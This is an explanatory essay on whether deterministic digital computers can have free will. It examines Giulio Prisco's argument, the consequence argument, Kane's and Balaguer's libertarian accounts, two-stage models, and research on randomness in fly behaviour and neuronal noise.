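# Can a deterministic digital computer have free will?

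## The argument and the terms it uses

Free will, or free agency, is an agent's capacity to choose among alternatives and control which of them it carries out. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether human beings could have this capacity if earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything they do. Digital computers raise the question more sharply, because engineers design them so that their present state, program and input determine what they do next.

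One argument that a deterministic digital computer cannot have free will comes from Giulio Prisco, a futurist writer who publishes the newsletter *Turing Church*. In *More thoughts on sentient computers*, a post of 16 February, Prisco (2023) distinguished two kinds of consciousness. A passively conscious being watches the world unfold and may have the illusion of acting freely, but only an actively conscious being makes choices. Prisco used the word "sentience" only for the active kind. In an earlier post, he had denied that today's computers could be sentient in this sense, though he had never doubted that a digital computer might be passively conscious.

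Prisco's reason concerned bits, the zeros and ones that a computer stores and processes. He then thought that sentience depends on unpredictable quantum processes in the brain, which cause random bit flips, where a 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0 without anything earlier dictating the change. In a digital computer, a bit flips when and only when the program dictates it. Input from outside does not change this, because the program handles input by rule too, for instance by doing one thing if a reading exceeds a certain value and another if it does not. A random flip in such a machine is an error, and engineers equip the machine to correct errors. Prisco inferred that nothing new ever happens in such a system, and that without novelty there is no free will.

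Later in 2023 he restated the position in *Bats and bits*, an essay in the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*. He had thought that real free agency could rest only on the irreducible uncertainty "of chaos and quantum reality" in the brains of people, dogs and other animals. He also defines free will in the essay as the ability to cause change and to make choices "not entirely determined by the rest of the universe", meaning everything except the one who chooses.

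In numbered form the argument is this:

1. An agent has free will only if events that nothing in the past fixes contribute to its choices.
2. Such events contribute to the choices of human beings and other animals, through quantum processes in their brains.
3. Engineers design digital computers so that no such event contributes to what the computer does.
4. Therefore digital computers do not have free will.

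The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone. Prisco needs premise 2 to distinguish brains from computers, because without it premise 1 would rule out free will in people too. The conclusion does not cover all machines. Prisco expected future engineers to build materials that reproduce the relevant quantum phenomena, and he thought quantum computers might be enough.

Critics of the argument dispute different premises. Compatibilists, who think that free will can exist even if the past fixes everything, reject premise 1. For the purposes of this argument, they include the philosopher Christian List, who proposes in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) to ask whether the best explanation of a system treats it as an agent that chooses between options, whatever its low-level algorithm is like. A physicist or neuroscientist may instead reject premise 2 because they think quantum events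 in the brain average out long before they could affect a decision. People who know hardware may object to premise 3, since many processors contain circuits that turn physical noise into random numbers.

People who think that nobody has free will can accept the conclusion about computers and still object to the argument. Some reject premise 2. Others raise the luck objection, which holds that an undetermined choice is a matter of chance and so not under the agent's control. This objection is consistent with all the premises, because premise 1 gives a necessary condition for freedom, not a sufficient one. But if the objection is sound, random events give people no more freedom than computers have, and adding such events to a machine would not bring it any closer to free will.

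In *More thoughts on sentient computers*, a reply to Prisco on the Extropy mailing list four days after the post, Resch (2023) directly denied premise 1. He argued that carrying out an agent's will faithfully requires determinism, since randomness of any kind only introduces errors. He also pointed to processor instructions that draw random numbers from thermal noise, and asked whether Prisco would call an AI sentient if it used them but deny sentience to one that used numbers computed by a rule. Someone who holds premise 1 need not answer yes, and can reply that the machine using thermal noise has met one requirement but may fail others.

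### Prisco's revision

Prisco softened his view in the same post that explained it. He wrote that he was "warming up" to more flexible concepts of determinism and free will that can coexist, and in the post's subtitle he allowed that digital computers may be sentient after all, with their own type of free will. He gave up the assumption that in a deterministic universe the past determines the future. He counted this as his second change of mind. At first he had believed that a computer could be a free agent, because he was himself a physical system and a free agent; then for some years he denied it. *Irrational mechanics, draft Ch. 12* (Prisco, 2024) repeats both this count and the definition of free will from *Bats and bits*.

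The idea behind the revision appears in *Irrational mechanics, draft Ch. 4* (Prisco, October 2023). Prisco calls it global determinism and credits Emily Adlam, a philosopher of physics, with formulating it clearly. Under global determinism, the whole of space and time uniquely fixes what happens at each place and moment, and no part of it, including the past, is enough to do so. The universe then resembles a sudoku, in which the rules constrain all the squares jointly and no square has to come first.

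A later post, Turing Church's *Cellular automata, downward causation, and libertarian determinism*, illustrates the idea with a small program. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that a fixed rule updates step by step. Prisco used a reversible rule, so the program can also run backwards from any row. He ran it forwards, stopped it, and flipped one bit to represent a free choice. Then he ran it back to time zero, which gave different initial conditions from the original ones, and ran it forwards again. The new history obeys the rule at every step and contains the choice. Prisco writes that one could equally say the new past had always been the real past.

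The person at the keyboard flips the bit in the program, so the exercise shows how a choice can fit into a lawful history but leaves open what makes the choice. The revision puts premise 1 of the numbered argument in doubt. If Prisco's later view is right, a free choice could still occur in a machine whose every state follows by rule from the one before. Premise 3 may remain true of computers as engineers build them, but it would no longer show that computers lack free will.

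### The basic terms

*Determinism* is the thesis that a system's complete state at one time, together with the laws it follows, fixes every later state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* (2003) defines it for the world as a whole as the thesis that earlier events and conditions, together with the laws of nature, necessitate every event. Equivalently, if two histories both obey the laws and agree completely at one moment, they agree at every later moment. For example, if an ideal clockwork model of the planets is twice set to the same position and wound to the same tension, it moves the same way both times.

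*Indeterminism* is the view that determinism is false, so the same complete state can lead to different later states. If the laws give an atom a one-in-two chance of decaying within the hour and nothing else determines whether it decays, two atoms in exactly the same state can differ an hour later.

An outcome is *irreducibly random* if no fact about the past determines it. The usual example, on standard interpretations of quantum mechanics, is the moment a radioactive atom decays. A coin that has landed under a cup is different, because one side is already up and the players do not know which.

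*Chaos* is deterministic behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so that long-range prediction fails. If you release a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) twice, from very slightly different positions, the two swings soon look nothing alike. The system is still deterministic, because exactly the same starting state always gives the same motion.

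Prisco's essay nevertheless lists chaos beside quantum reality as a source of irreducible uncertainty. His October 2023 draft chapter contains a possible reason, taken from the physicist Nicolas Gisin. Classical mechanics is deterministic only if the starting state consists of infinitely precise numbers, all of whose digits exist from the beginning. Gisin proposes that the digits come into being as time passes. In a chaotic system, digits far beyond the decimal point eventually make a visible difference, so the future of such a system would be open if Gisin is right. His proposal revises the physics, and the ordinary meaning of "chaos" does not include that revision.

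*Pseudo-random numbers* pass tests of randomness, but a program computes them by a fixed rule from a starting value, the seed. A video game that builds its landscapes from these numbers shows two players the same mountains if both enter the same seed.

The remaining terms name positions about free will, and one example can illustrate all of them. Suppose the state of the world a century ago, together with the laws of nature, already fixed that a diner would order the soup tonight.

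*Compatibilism* is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. A compatibilist can say that the diner ordered the soup freely if, for example, she wanted it, weighed it against the fish and would have ordered the fish if she had preferred it.

*Incompatibilism* is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. An incompatibilist would say that the diner did not order freely, however carefully she read the menu.

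*Libertarianism* about free will, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, holds that incompatibilism is true and that some agents have free will, and therefore that determinism is false. A libertarian who is confident that the diner chose freely will conclude that the state of the world a century ago did not determine her order.

The dispute is partly about the word "can". Libertarians say that a free agent must have alternative possibilities, meaning more than one course of action it can take, and that this requires an open future. As List points out, some compatibilists also require alternative possibilities but define them so that a deterministic agent can have them, while others drop the requirement.

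### Undetermined, unpredictable, uncontrolled

Arguments about free will and machines often confuse three properties. An event is undetermined if the past does not fix it. It is unpredictable if nobody can work it out beforehand, which depends on what observers know and how much they can compute. A system is uncontrolled from outside if no other agent steers it.

People have long tended to treat determinism and predictability as the same thing. In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace explained determinism by imagining a vast intelligence that could know the whole future, and in the twentieth, Karl Popper defined determinism in terms of predictability. A later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes the two. According to the entry, no intelligence that is part of a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's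 actual future, and chaos can prevent any reasonable finite agent from predicting even a small system over a limited time. The future can still be fixed despite these limits on prediction.

Prediction can also fail when a device receives the prediction and is built to do something else. The philosopher Jenann Ismael discusses these counterpredictive devices in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019). One example is a box with a red and a green lamp, wired to light the green one if it receives the prediction "red" and the red one if it receives "green". Whichever prediction the box receives will be wrong, even though its wiring is deterministic.

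Something can also be predictable without being determined. Nothing fixes when a given radioactive atom will decay, yet a physicist can predict very accurately what fraction of a large lump will be left after a year. List gives a human example. He dislikes alcohol, and his friends correctly predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he thinks the choice is still his.

Control from outside is independent of both determinism and predictability. A pendulum swinging in an empty room is deterministic, but no one controls it. If a puppeteer pulls the strings according to the clicks of a Geiger counter, the puppet's movements are undetermined and unpredictable, but the puppet is still entirely under the puppeteer's control.

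Prisco's wording involves all three properties. He calls today's computers deterministic and adds that an observer could in principle predict their behaviour from an earlier state of the universe. He defines free will in terms of independence from everything outside the chooser. How demanding that definition is depends on whether "the rest of the universe" includes the past. If the phrase means only the chooser's present surroundings, a deterministic system can satisfy the definition, because what it does also depends on its internal state. Premise 1 needs the broader reading, which also includes the time before the chooser existed. On that reading, the rest of the universe fixes every choice in a deterministic world, so nobody there satisfies the definition.

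### How philosophers divide

The best figures on professional opinion come from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which Bourget and Chalmers (2023) describe in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in departments in English-speaking countries and the rest publishing in English elsewhere. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey, and 1,758 gave an answer on free will that was counted. PhilPeople's *Free will* page gives the percentages to two decimal places.

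| Position | Accept or lean towards | Share | Share endorsing only this position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 1,040 | 59.16% | 57.68% |
| Libertarianism | 331 | 18.83% | 18.20% |
| No free will | 197 | 11.21% | 10.58% |
| Other answers | 200 | 11.4% | – |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one position. Among the other answers, 4.55% of respondents were agnostic or undecided, 2.62% held an alternative view and 2.50% found the question too unclear to answer.

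The 2009 survey covered a narrower group than the 2020 survey, so their totals are not directly comparable. When Bourget and Chalmers restrict the 2020 answers to similar departments and count them in the same way, compatibilism rises from 59.08% in 2009 to 62.81% in 2020, libertarianism falls from 13.75% to 12.81%, and the denial of free will falls from 12.24% to 10.03%.

By these numbers, about three in five respondents reject premise 1 or lean toward rejecting it, at least for human beings. The question did not mention computers. Fewer than one in four of the invited philosophers completed the survey, and Bourget and Chalmers do not treat the results as a guide to which views are true, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

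A smaller group answered the same survey's question about quantum mechanics, which bears on premise 2. Of these respondents, 21.9% favoured hidden-variable interpretations, 19.4% many-worlds, 17.1% collapse and 12.8% epistemic interpretations, while 32.0% gave other answers. In collapse interpretations, the outcomes of quantum events are irreducibly random. Many-worlds is deterministic if all the worlds are considered together. The best-known hidden-variable theory, which David Bohm developed in the 1950s, is also deterministic.

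## A businesswoman's torn decision: why free choice might need indeterminism

According to Premise 1 of the numbered argument, free will requires events that nothing in the past determines. The best-known case for such a requirement is the consequence argument, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen published in 1975. In *Metaphysics*, van Inwagen (2009) compares a decision to a fork in a road and says that having free will means being able, at least sometimes, to take more than one of the forks.

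In *Thinking about Free Will*, van Inwagen explains the root of the argument using the example of Alice, a prisoner in a deterministic world who will not escape. If she can nevertheless escape, she can bring about a future in which she does. Any such future must break off from the actual past, follow a past that differs from the actual one all the way back to the Big Bang, or obey different laws of nature. Van Inwagen thinks it is obvious that Alice cannot bring about any of these.

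### The consequence argument

The formal version uses the symbol N. "N p" means that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. The box □ means "necessarily", and the arrow → means "if … then". Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets out van Inwagen's two rules of inference:

- Rule α: from □p, infer N p. For example, no one has a choice about whether 2 + 2 = 4.
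- Rule β: from N p and N(p → q), infer N q. If no one has a choice about whether the dam breaks, and no one has a choice about whether the village floods if the dam breaks, then no one has a choice about whether the village floods.

Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some time before there were any people, and let L be all the laws of nature taken together. Let P be any truth, for instance that a certain woman stopped this morning to help the victim of an assault. The argument then runs:

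1. □((P₀ & L) → P), which follows from determinism.
2. □(P₀ → (L → P)), from 1 by logic.
3. N(P₀ → (L → P)), from 2 by rule α.
4. N P₀, a premise.
5. N(L → P), from 3 and 4 by rule β.
6. N L, a premise.
7. N P, from 5 and 6 by rule β.

Since P could be any truth, it follows that in a deterministic world no one has ever had a choice about anything. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* calls the premises at steps 4 and 6 the fixity of the past and the fixity of the laws. Some compatibilists deny one of them. In *Ginet's Principle*, van Inwagen (2025) defends the fixity of the past through the principle that our freedom is "the freedom to add to the given past". On this principle, anything a person is able to do would result in a world that shares some of its history with ours.

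The argument relies mostly on rule β, and in 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that the rule fails on van Inwagen's original definition of N. Together with rule α, it implies that if no one has a choice about p and no one has a choice about q, then no one has a choice about whether both are true. ("If p, then if q, then both p and q" is a logical truth, so rule α applies to it, and applying rule β twice gives the result.) Suppose that someone could have tossed a coin but did not. The coin did not fall heads, and no one had a choice about that, because no one can choose to make a coin fall heads. Likewise, no one had a choice about its not falling tails. But the person did have a choice about whether it fell neither heads nor tails, because a toss would have made it land on one side or the other.

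Van Inwagen responded by changing the definition. He now calls a truth untouchable if no human being has ever been able to act in such a way that it *might* then have been false. Someone could have tossed the coin, and it might then have fallen heads. So "the coin did not fall heads" is not untouchable, and the counterexample no longer has true premises. Hausmann argues that rule β is valid on the new definition. A truth is untouchable just when it would still be true if anyone did any of the things they are able to do. If p and "if p, then q" would both still be true, then q would be true as well.

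In *The Consequence Argument*, Uzquiano describes another repair, which restricts the rule to cases where "if p, then q" is a necessary truth. This also blocks the coin example, where the conditional is not necessary because a coin that does not fall heads could still fall tails. Under the restricted rule, the argument has to use the single premise that no one has a choice about the past and the laws together.

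The counterexample may also be weaker than it looks. According to *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022), it succeeds only on a certain reading of "no choice about", and only if one denies the principle of conditional excluded middle. This principle implies that there is a fact about how the coin would have landed if someone had tossed it. If it would have fallen heads, the person could have done something that would have made "the coin did not fall heads" false, so the premise that they had no choice about its truth is mistaken. If it would have fallen tails, the corresponding premise about tails is mistaken.

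So there are good reasons to think that some version of the argument is valid, but van Inwagen's repair makes its premises harder to defend. They now require that no one can do anything after which a law of nature might have been false, which is a stronger claim than that no one can make a law false. Hausmann leaves open whether the past and the laws are beyond our control in this stronger sense. Van Inwagen is less confident of the revised rule than he once was of the original.

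This argument also does not fully establish premise 1, which concerns a particular agent's choices. A random decay in a distant galaxy would make determinism false, but it would not give anyone on Earth a choice. Applying the same reasoning to a single agent solves this problem. Let P₀ describe the agent's state when it began to exist and everything that has reached it from outside since then. If P₀ and the laws fix what the agent does, and the agent has no choice about either, then it has no choice about what it does. (Its earlier acts may have influenced what reached it later, but the same reasoning applies to those acts.) On this version, the undetermined events must occur inside the agent, because random events outside it are only further input.

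### Ultimate responsibility and self-forming actions

Robert Kane, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, is also an incompatibilist, but he thinks that disputes over what an agent "could have done" end in stalemate because the two sides understand "can" differently. Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, starts from ultimate responsibility. An agent is ultimately responsible for an action only if she is also responsible for any cause, reason or motive that was sufficient to bring it about. If the action follows from her character, she must be at least partly responsible for that character through earlier voluntary choices. But those choices may have followed from the character she had then, for which she must also be partly responsible. This regress never ends unless some actions in her life had no sufficient cause or motive. Kane calls these *self-forming actions*. Because they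 lack a sufficient cause, the past does not determine them.

Other free actions can be determined. When Martin Luther broke with the Church in Rome, he said he could do no other, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett has used the case to argue that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. Kane, in *Free Will: New Perspectives on an Ancient Problem*, grants that Luther may have been right about himself, but holds that he still acted of his own free will if earlier undetermined choices had helped form the character he acted from. Campbell (2017), in *Self-Forming Actions, Snap Decisions, and Indeterminism*, thinks Dennett's attack on the distinction between undetermined and determined free actions relies on controversial assumptions, but argues that snap decisions are a problem for that distinction.

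Van Inwagen also thinks that free choices are rare at best, for a different reason. He argues that an agent is unable to choose one option if the case for the other seems to her clearly and decisively stronger. She chooses freely only when she has considered reasons on different sides and found no obvious answer. On his view, someone who picks up a ringing telephone without thinking was not able to let it ring. Van Inwagen, like Kane, traces responsibility for unfree acts back to earlier free ones. A middle-aged politician may be unable to refuse a bribe and still be responsible for taking it, because he made himself corrupt by free choices in his youth. Dennett accepted the reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion, and thanked van Inwagen for a "lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism".

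Kane does not think that an undetermined outcome is enough for freedom. He imagines that he means to press the button for coffee without cream, but a random event in his nerves makes him press the button for coffee with cream. Nothing fixed which button he would press, and he could have pressed the right one, but he did not press the wrong one freely. Kane then imagines a world in which God has set everyone's motives and purposes in advance and chance makes some of their attempts go wrong. People in that world can do otherwise, but only by accident, and Kane argues that they lack free will. For an action to be self-forming, the agent must be able to act either way voluntarily, intentionally and for reasons.

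### The businesswoman

Kane's main example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants to stop and call for help because she thinks it's the right thing to do, but she also wants to go on because missing the meeting would hurt her career. Neither motive is clearly stronger, and they are too different in kind for her to compare on a single scale.

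Kane suggests that two connected networks of neurons in the woman's brain correspond to her two sets of motives, one taking her moral reasons as input and the other her ambitious ones. Impulses circulate in feedback loops in each network. The conflict moves the relevant parts of the brain away from thermodynamic equilibrium, which Kane describes as a "stirring up of chaos" that makes them sensitive to undetermined events in single neurons. Chaos alone would leave the outcome determined, as it does with the double pendulum. But if some of the tiny differences that chaos amplifies come from quantum events that nothing in the past fixes, then the amplified result isn't fixed by the past either. Because the networks are connected, each is a source of undetermined noise for the other. The woman has made her choice when activity in one of them reaches a threshold.

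On this account she makes two efforts of will at once, one to choose to help and one to choose to go on, and the noise from her desire to do one hinders her effort to choose the other. In Kane's view she is aware only of a hard decision in which strong motives pull her in different directions, not of two efforts. He points out that the brain processes different kinds of information in parallel in perception, and suggests that it may do the same when it chooses. Trying to do two incompatible things, such as opening a door and keeping it shut, would normally be irrational. Kane thinks it is reasonable here because both motives matter to the woman, and she would be taking one of them lightly if she made no effort to act on it.

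Kane argues that the businesswoman can be responsible for an undetermined choice by starting with simpler cases in which chance is an obstacle to what someone is trying to do. A husband who is arguing with his wife swings his arm down on her glass table, meaning to break it. Undetermined events in his nerves affect the force of the blow, so whether the glass will break is open until the last moment. If it does break, he can hardly blame chance, because he was trying to break it and succeeded. The businesswoman, by contrast, is trying to do two things. Whether she stops to help or goes to her meeting, she succeeds in something she was trying to do, for reasons that she endorses as she chooses.

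Kane writes that whether brains contain the right sort of indeterminism is an empirical question, which he does not think philosophy can settle. Doyle reports in *Free Will: The Scandal in Philosophy* that Kane came to rely on the quantum and thermal noise always present in the brain, rather than on individual quantum events that affect individual decisions. Thermal noise would serve his purpose only if it is undetermined, and not just too complicated to follow.

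### The replay test

Suppose God returns the universe a thousand times to its state shortly before the businesswoman decided, and each time lets it run forward again. If her choice was undetermined, she helps the victim in some runs and walks on in others. Her character and reasons are the same at the start of every run, so the difference between her helping and walking on looks like luck.

Van Inwagen devised this test in a 2000 paper, which *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes. In his version, another Alice must either lie or tell the truth. After a hundred replays, she has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times, counting the original run. After a thousand, the figures are 493 and 508. Van Inwagen thinks anyone who watched the replays would become convinced that the next result was a matter of chance. If the next run is a matter of chance, it is hard to see why the original run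 was not. Van Inwagen nevertheless believes in free will, and concludes that it is a mystery.

In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo raises a related challenge. He argues that libertarians have no plausible way to distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomized outcomes that nobody would count as exercises of free will. If he is right, libertarians cannot plausibly explain how the businesswoman's decision differs from letting a lottery machine choose for her.

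Pruss (2022) objects to treating the replays as evidence. A test cannot count against a hypothesis on every possible result. Pruss argues that the other possible results are either neutral about the agent's control or count against it, so the result that van Inwagen describes must be neutral or count in favour. This is a fair reply if the replays are an experiment, but the worry does not depend on the statistics, because one can ask what made the difference between just two runs.

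Kane accepts that the same past could lead to either choice, but he admits that this can sound absurd. In his example, Jane deliberates about whether to vacation in Hawaii or Colorado and comes to prefer Hawaii. If her choice is undetermined, exactly the same deliberation might have ended with her choosing Colorado. If it had, she might well suspect that something was wrong with her brain. The businesswoman, by contrast, has not come to prefer either option before she chooses, so neither choice goes against a judgment she had already reached.

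Kane also replies that words like "luck" and "chance" already suggest that something is out of a person's control, whereas "undetermined" means only that earlier events did not make the outcome inevitable. An undetermined choice can still have causes. Kane compares the noise in the woman's brain to a vaccination that fails. The vaccination lowered the probability of the disease, so it was relevant, but the virus caused the disease. Similarly, the noise lowered the probability of the choice she made, but her reasons and effort caused it.

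A second reply concerns timing. Kane says that the woman's effort is itself indeterminate and lasts until she chooses, so there is no moment after the effort when chance decides. The outcome does depend on whether certain neurons fire, and she does not control them individually. But people do not control individual neurons when they swing an arm either. They control the larger process, which can reach its goal even if some neurons interfere.

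Kane concedes that indeterminism reduces control, but denies that it reduces responsibility when the agent succeeds. Suppose three assassins each kill a prime minister. Random wavering of the arm left one with a 50% chance of success and another with an 80% chance, while the third was certain to succeed. Nobody would sentence them to 50, 80 and 100 years in prison to match those chances.

The assassins show that someone can be fully responsible for an outcome that might not have happened. They help less with the replay test, because each assassin had only one aim and chance affected whether he achieved it, whereas chance affects which of two aims the woman acts on. Mansur (2019), in *On Robert Kane's Account of Self-Forming Actions*, concludes that self-forming actions happen by chance after all, so agents are not responsible for them. Kane agrees that the woman had no conclusive reason for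 her choice. He calls such a choice a "value experiment", whose justification lies in the future, and compares her to a novelist whose heroine is not yet developed enough for her past to settle what she will do next. Kane has answered the objection if control requires only that the woman act for her own reasons whichever way she goes. If something about her must also explain why she helped *rather than* walked on, he has not, and neither could any theory on which exactly the same past can lead to either choice.

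Mark Balaguer defends a similar view without the two simultaneous efforts. In *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem* (2010), he discusses "torn decisions," in which a person has reasons for two or more options, has no view about which is best, and chooses without resolving the conflict. Suppose the tied options are about equally probable at the moment of choice, and nothing except the person's reasons and conscious thinking influences which one she picks. The decision is her conscious, purposeful act, and Balaguer argues that she authors and controls it because nothing else settles the matter. A hidden cause in her brain that favored one option would reduce her control. He can accept that she would choose differently in different replays, since she is the one who chooses in each.

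A critic may object that nothing external determines when a radioactive atom decays, yet the atom has no control over anything. Balaguer has to reply that a decay is not a decision. In his argument, indeterminism only keeps other influences from determining the woman's choice. The choice is her own because the undetermined event is itself a conscious decision, but the critic will want to know why that gives her control.

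### Chance before the choice: the two-stage model

Other philosophers place chance earlier, before the decision itself. In a two-stage model, a partly random process supplies possibilities, and a determined process then chooses among them. Information Philosopher's *Two-Stage Models of Free Will* finds the idea in William James as early as 1884, and later in Henri Poincaré and Karl Popper. Dennett proposed a version in 1978, in which considerations come to mind in a partly undetermined way, and the agent discards those that seem irrelevant and reasons from the rest to a decision. In Alfred Mele's 1995 version, it is undetermined which of an agent's beliefs come to mind while she deliberates, but her assessment of them can be deterministic. Calude and Poznanović (2014), in *Free Will and Randomness*, note that Dennett called his model Valerian, after the poet Paul Valéry, who wrote of invention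 that "the one makes up combinations; the other one chooses".

Suppose the businesswoman may or may not remember, as she passes the alley, that a colleague was once attacked nearby. If she remembers, her reasoning leads her to stop; otherwise it leads her to go on. Replays of her morning can then end in different choices, but only if different considerations occur to her, and she never chooses against the balance of her reasons as she sees them.

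This model is not enough for someone who accepts Kane's requirement of ultimate responsibility. Chance affects only which memories come to the woman, and she does not control that. Once they have come, only one choice is possible, so at no point can she go either way for reasons of her own.

This need not have worried Dennett, who was a compatibilist. He did not deny that quantum events are undetermined, but he doubted that free will needs them, and he challenged Bob Doyle, of the Information Philosopher website, to explain why quantum randomness would be better than a computer's pseudo-random numbers. Doyle gave several answers in Information Philosopher's *Dennett's Indeterminism Challenge*. One is that an eavesdropper who discovers the rule behind pseudo-random numbers can decode a message that relies on them. That is a reason to want numbers that nobody can predict, but they need not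 be undetermined by the past. Doyle's other main answer is that only quantum randomness breaks the chain of causes that would determine the decision in advance. This does bear on free will, but it will persuade only people who already think such a chain threatens it. If Dennett was right, a two-stage agent could be free in a deterministic world, and the model does not support premise 1.

### What each theory requires of the randomness

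The two-stage model does not depend on neurons, and Kane's networks could in principle be made of some other material. Calude and Poznanović define free will in terms of available options and control over the outcome, and they do not require an agent to be conscious. Balaguer does require conscious decisions, but apart from that, one can state what each theory requires of randomness without mentioning brains.

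All of these views require irreducible randomness, except Dennett's version of the two-stage model, where pseudo-random numbers would be enough. Noise that only interferes with carrying out a choice, as when Kane presses the wrong coffee button, doesn't meet the requirements of any of these views.

| Theory | Where the randomness occurs | When it occurs | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence argument, applied to one agent | Inside the agent, in the process that leads to its choice | At any time up to the choice | Leaves more than one choice possible, given the agent's initial state, its input and the laws |
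| Kane | In two competing efforts of the agent, each of which is a source of noise for the other | Throughout both efforts, until one of them succeeds, in choices that form the agent's later motives | Hinders each effort without preventing it, so that the agent can succeed in either |
| Balaguer | In the agent's conscious decision | At the moment of choice, when several options are tied for best | Leaves the tied options about equally probable, with no outside influence on which one the agent chooses |
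| Two-stage model | In the process that supplies options or considerations | During deliberation, before the agent's evaluation settles the choice | Varies what the agent considers, after which a determined process selects |

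## Flies, neurons and quantum events: whether brains have the required randomness

Premise 2 of the numbered argument is the biological claim that events not determined by the past contribute to the choices of people and other animals. This is true only if some events in nervous systems are irreducibly random and nervous systems amplify at least some of them enough to affect what an animal does. There is good evidence for amplification, but irreducible randomness is much harder to establish, because a researcher who sees an animal do two different things can almost never show that its brain was in exactly the same state before each one.

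### Flies in a blank drum

Experimenters can at least keep a fruit fly's surroundings almost constant. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) glued female flies to small copper hooks and attached each hook to a meter that recorded how hard the fly tried to turn left or right. Each fly flew on the spot for 30 minutes in the middle of a drum 58 millimetres across. For 13 flies the drum was white, evenly lit and blank, and nothing they did changed what they saw. Two comparison groups of 13 flies each could rotate the drum by trying to turn. One group saw a single black stripe and the other saw an evenly dashed wall.

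The flies in the blank drum kept making sharp turns, although nothing around them changed. To find out what sort of process caused the turns, the researchers compared the intervals between them with those several kinds of random process would produce.

In a Poisson process, the simplest kind of random process, a turn is equally likely at every moment, whatever has happened before. The clicks of a Geiger counter follow this pattern, but the flies left too many long gaps between turns to fit it. A Cox process, in which the rate of turning drifts at random, produces long gaps. But when the researchers shuffled the order of the flies' intervals, a statistical regularity disappeared, whereas shuffling made no significant difference to intervals from a Cox process. The timing of a fly's turns therefore depended partly on its earlier turns. A branched Poisson process, a cascade in which each random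 process drives the rate of the next, has some dependence of this kind, but the version the researchers fitted to the flies in the blank drum had weaker long-range correlations than the flies themselves.

In the last test, the researchers used part of each record to build models that predicted the rest. A linear model applies one rule to the whole record, while a nonlinear model gives most weight to past stretches that resemble the present one. If a record is mainly noise, giving more weight to similar stretches doesn't improve the forecast. For the flies, the forecasts improved as the models became more nonlinear, and they were much better for the raw turning force than for the intervals alone. Maye and colleagues concluded that a few nonlinear processes in the fly's brain start the turns, and that these processes are unstable, so small differences in their state grow.

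They did not have a working model of the mechanism. Their simulated fly, made of three linked nonlinear generators, showed the same nonlinear pattern only when they tuned it to be unstable, and then its output no longer resembled a real fly's.

Maye and colleagues describe the flies' behaviour as indeterministic, but in a weaker sense than premise 2 requires. They mean that nobody could predict the behaviour exactly from the fly's situation, and they add that the processes behind it "may very well be deterministic". The flies' spontaneous turning, where one might expect to find randomness, was more orderly than noise. This does not refute premise 2, since Maye and colleagues also accept that some noise is present, and an unstable process could amplify it.

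A blank drum also gives internal causes more influence than they usually have. In *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013) found that a single feature of what the fly sees can explain 93% of turning decisions in free flight.

### Noise in neurons

Neurons communicate by spikes, which are brief reversals of the voltage across the cell's outer membrane. The membrane contains ion channels, proteins that open to let charged atoms through. Surrounding molecules jostle these proteins, so the channels open and close somewhat irregularly. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, add more variability, because an arriving spike may or may not trigger the release of the neurotransmitter that carries the signal across.

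The effects of such irregularities can spread. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), Nolte, Reimann and colleagues built a detailed computer model of a piece of rat cortex with realistic sources of noise. Random neurotransmitter release was a critical source of variability in the model, and it made the network's activity diverge rapidly and chaotically. In 2010, Michael London and colleagues had studied how far the effect of one extra spike spreads through the cortex of living rats, and found that the spike causes further spikes in the neurons that receive it.

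Cortical activity is sometimes more reliable than this. In the model of Nolte and colleagues, even weak input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, could briefly overcome the chaos and produce spikes at reliable times. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports similar reliability in mice feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the recorded spikes came in periods of a few milliseconds after a touch. The number of spikes varied less from touch to touch than it would in a Poisson process, and often as little as is theoretically possible.

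Irregular spikes are also poor evidence of randomness, because deterministic neurons can produce them. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a model network in which each output neuron follows a deterministic rule, yet its spikes look like a Poisson process, even while the network sustains its own activity without outside noise. A standard measure of irregularity, which equals 1 for a Poisson process, was 0.97 while the network was receiving a signal and 1.06 while it was holding one in memory. Real neurons may behave similarly. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* reports that single cortical neurons can respond very reliably when experimenters stimulate them directly in a dish, and that their variability in a living brain largely reflects the activity of the network around them.

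The simulation of rat cortex has a related limitation. Programmers normally use pseudo-random numbers to generate the random events in such simulations, so a model can reproduce the variability of real cortex even though everything in it is determined.

### From thermal noise to quantum events

The jostling of ion channels is thermal noise, which comes from the motion of molecules. In classical physics, the positions and velocities of the molecules determine every collision, so the noise is random only in the sense that nobody can track it. On standard interpretations of quantum mechanics, molecules do not have exact positions and velocities. A slight change in how two molecules collide can greatly change the directions they move in afterwards, so repeated collisions should magnify quantum uncertainty. Thermal noise in the brain may therefore be irreducibly random.

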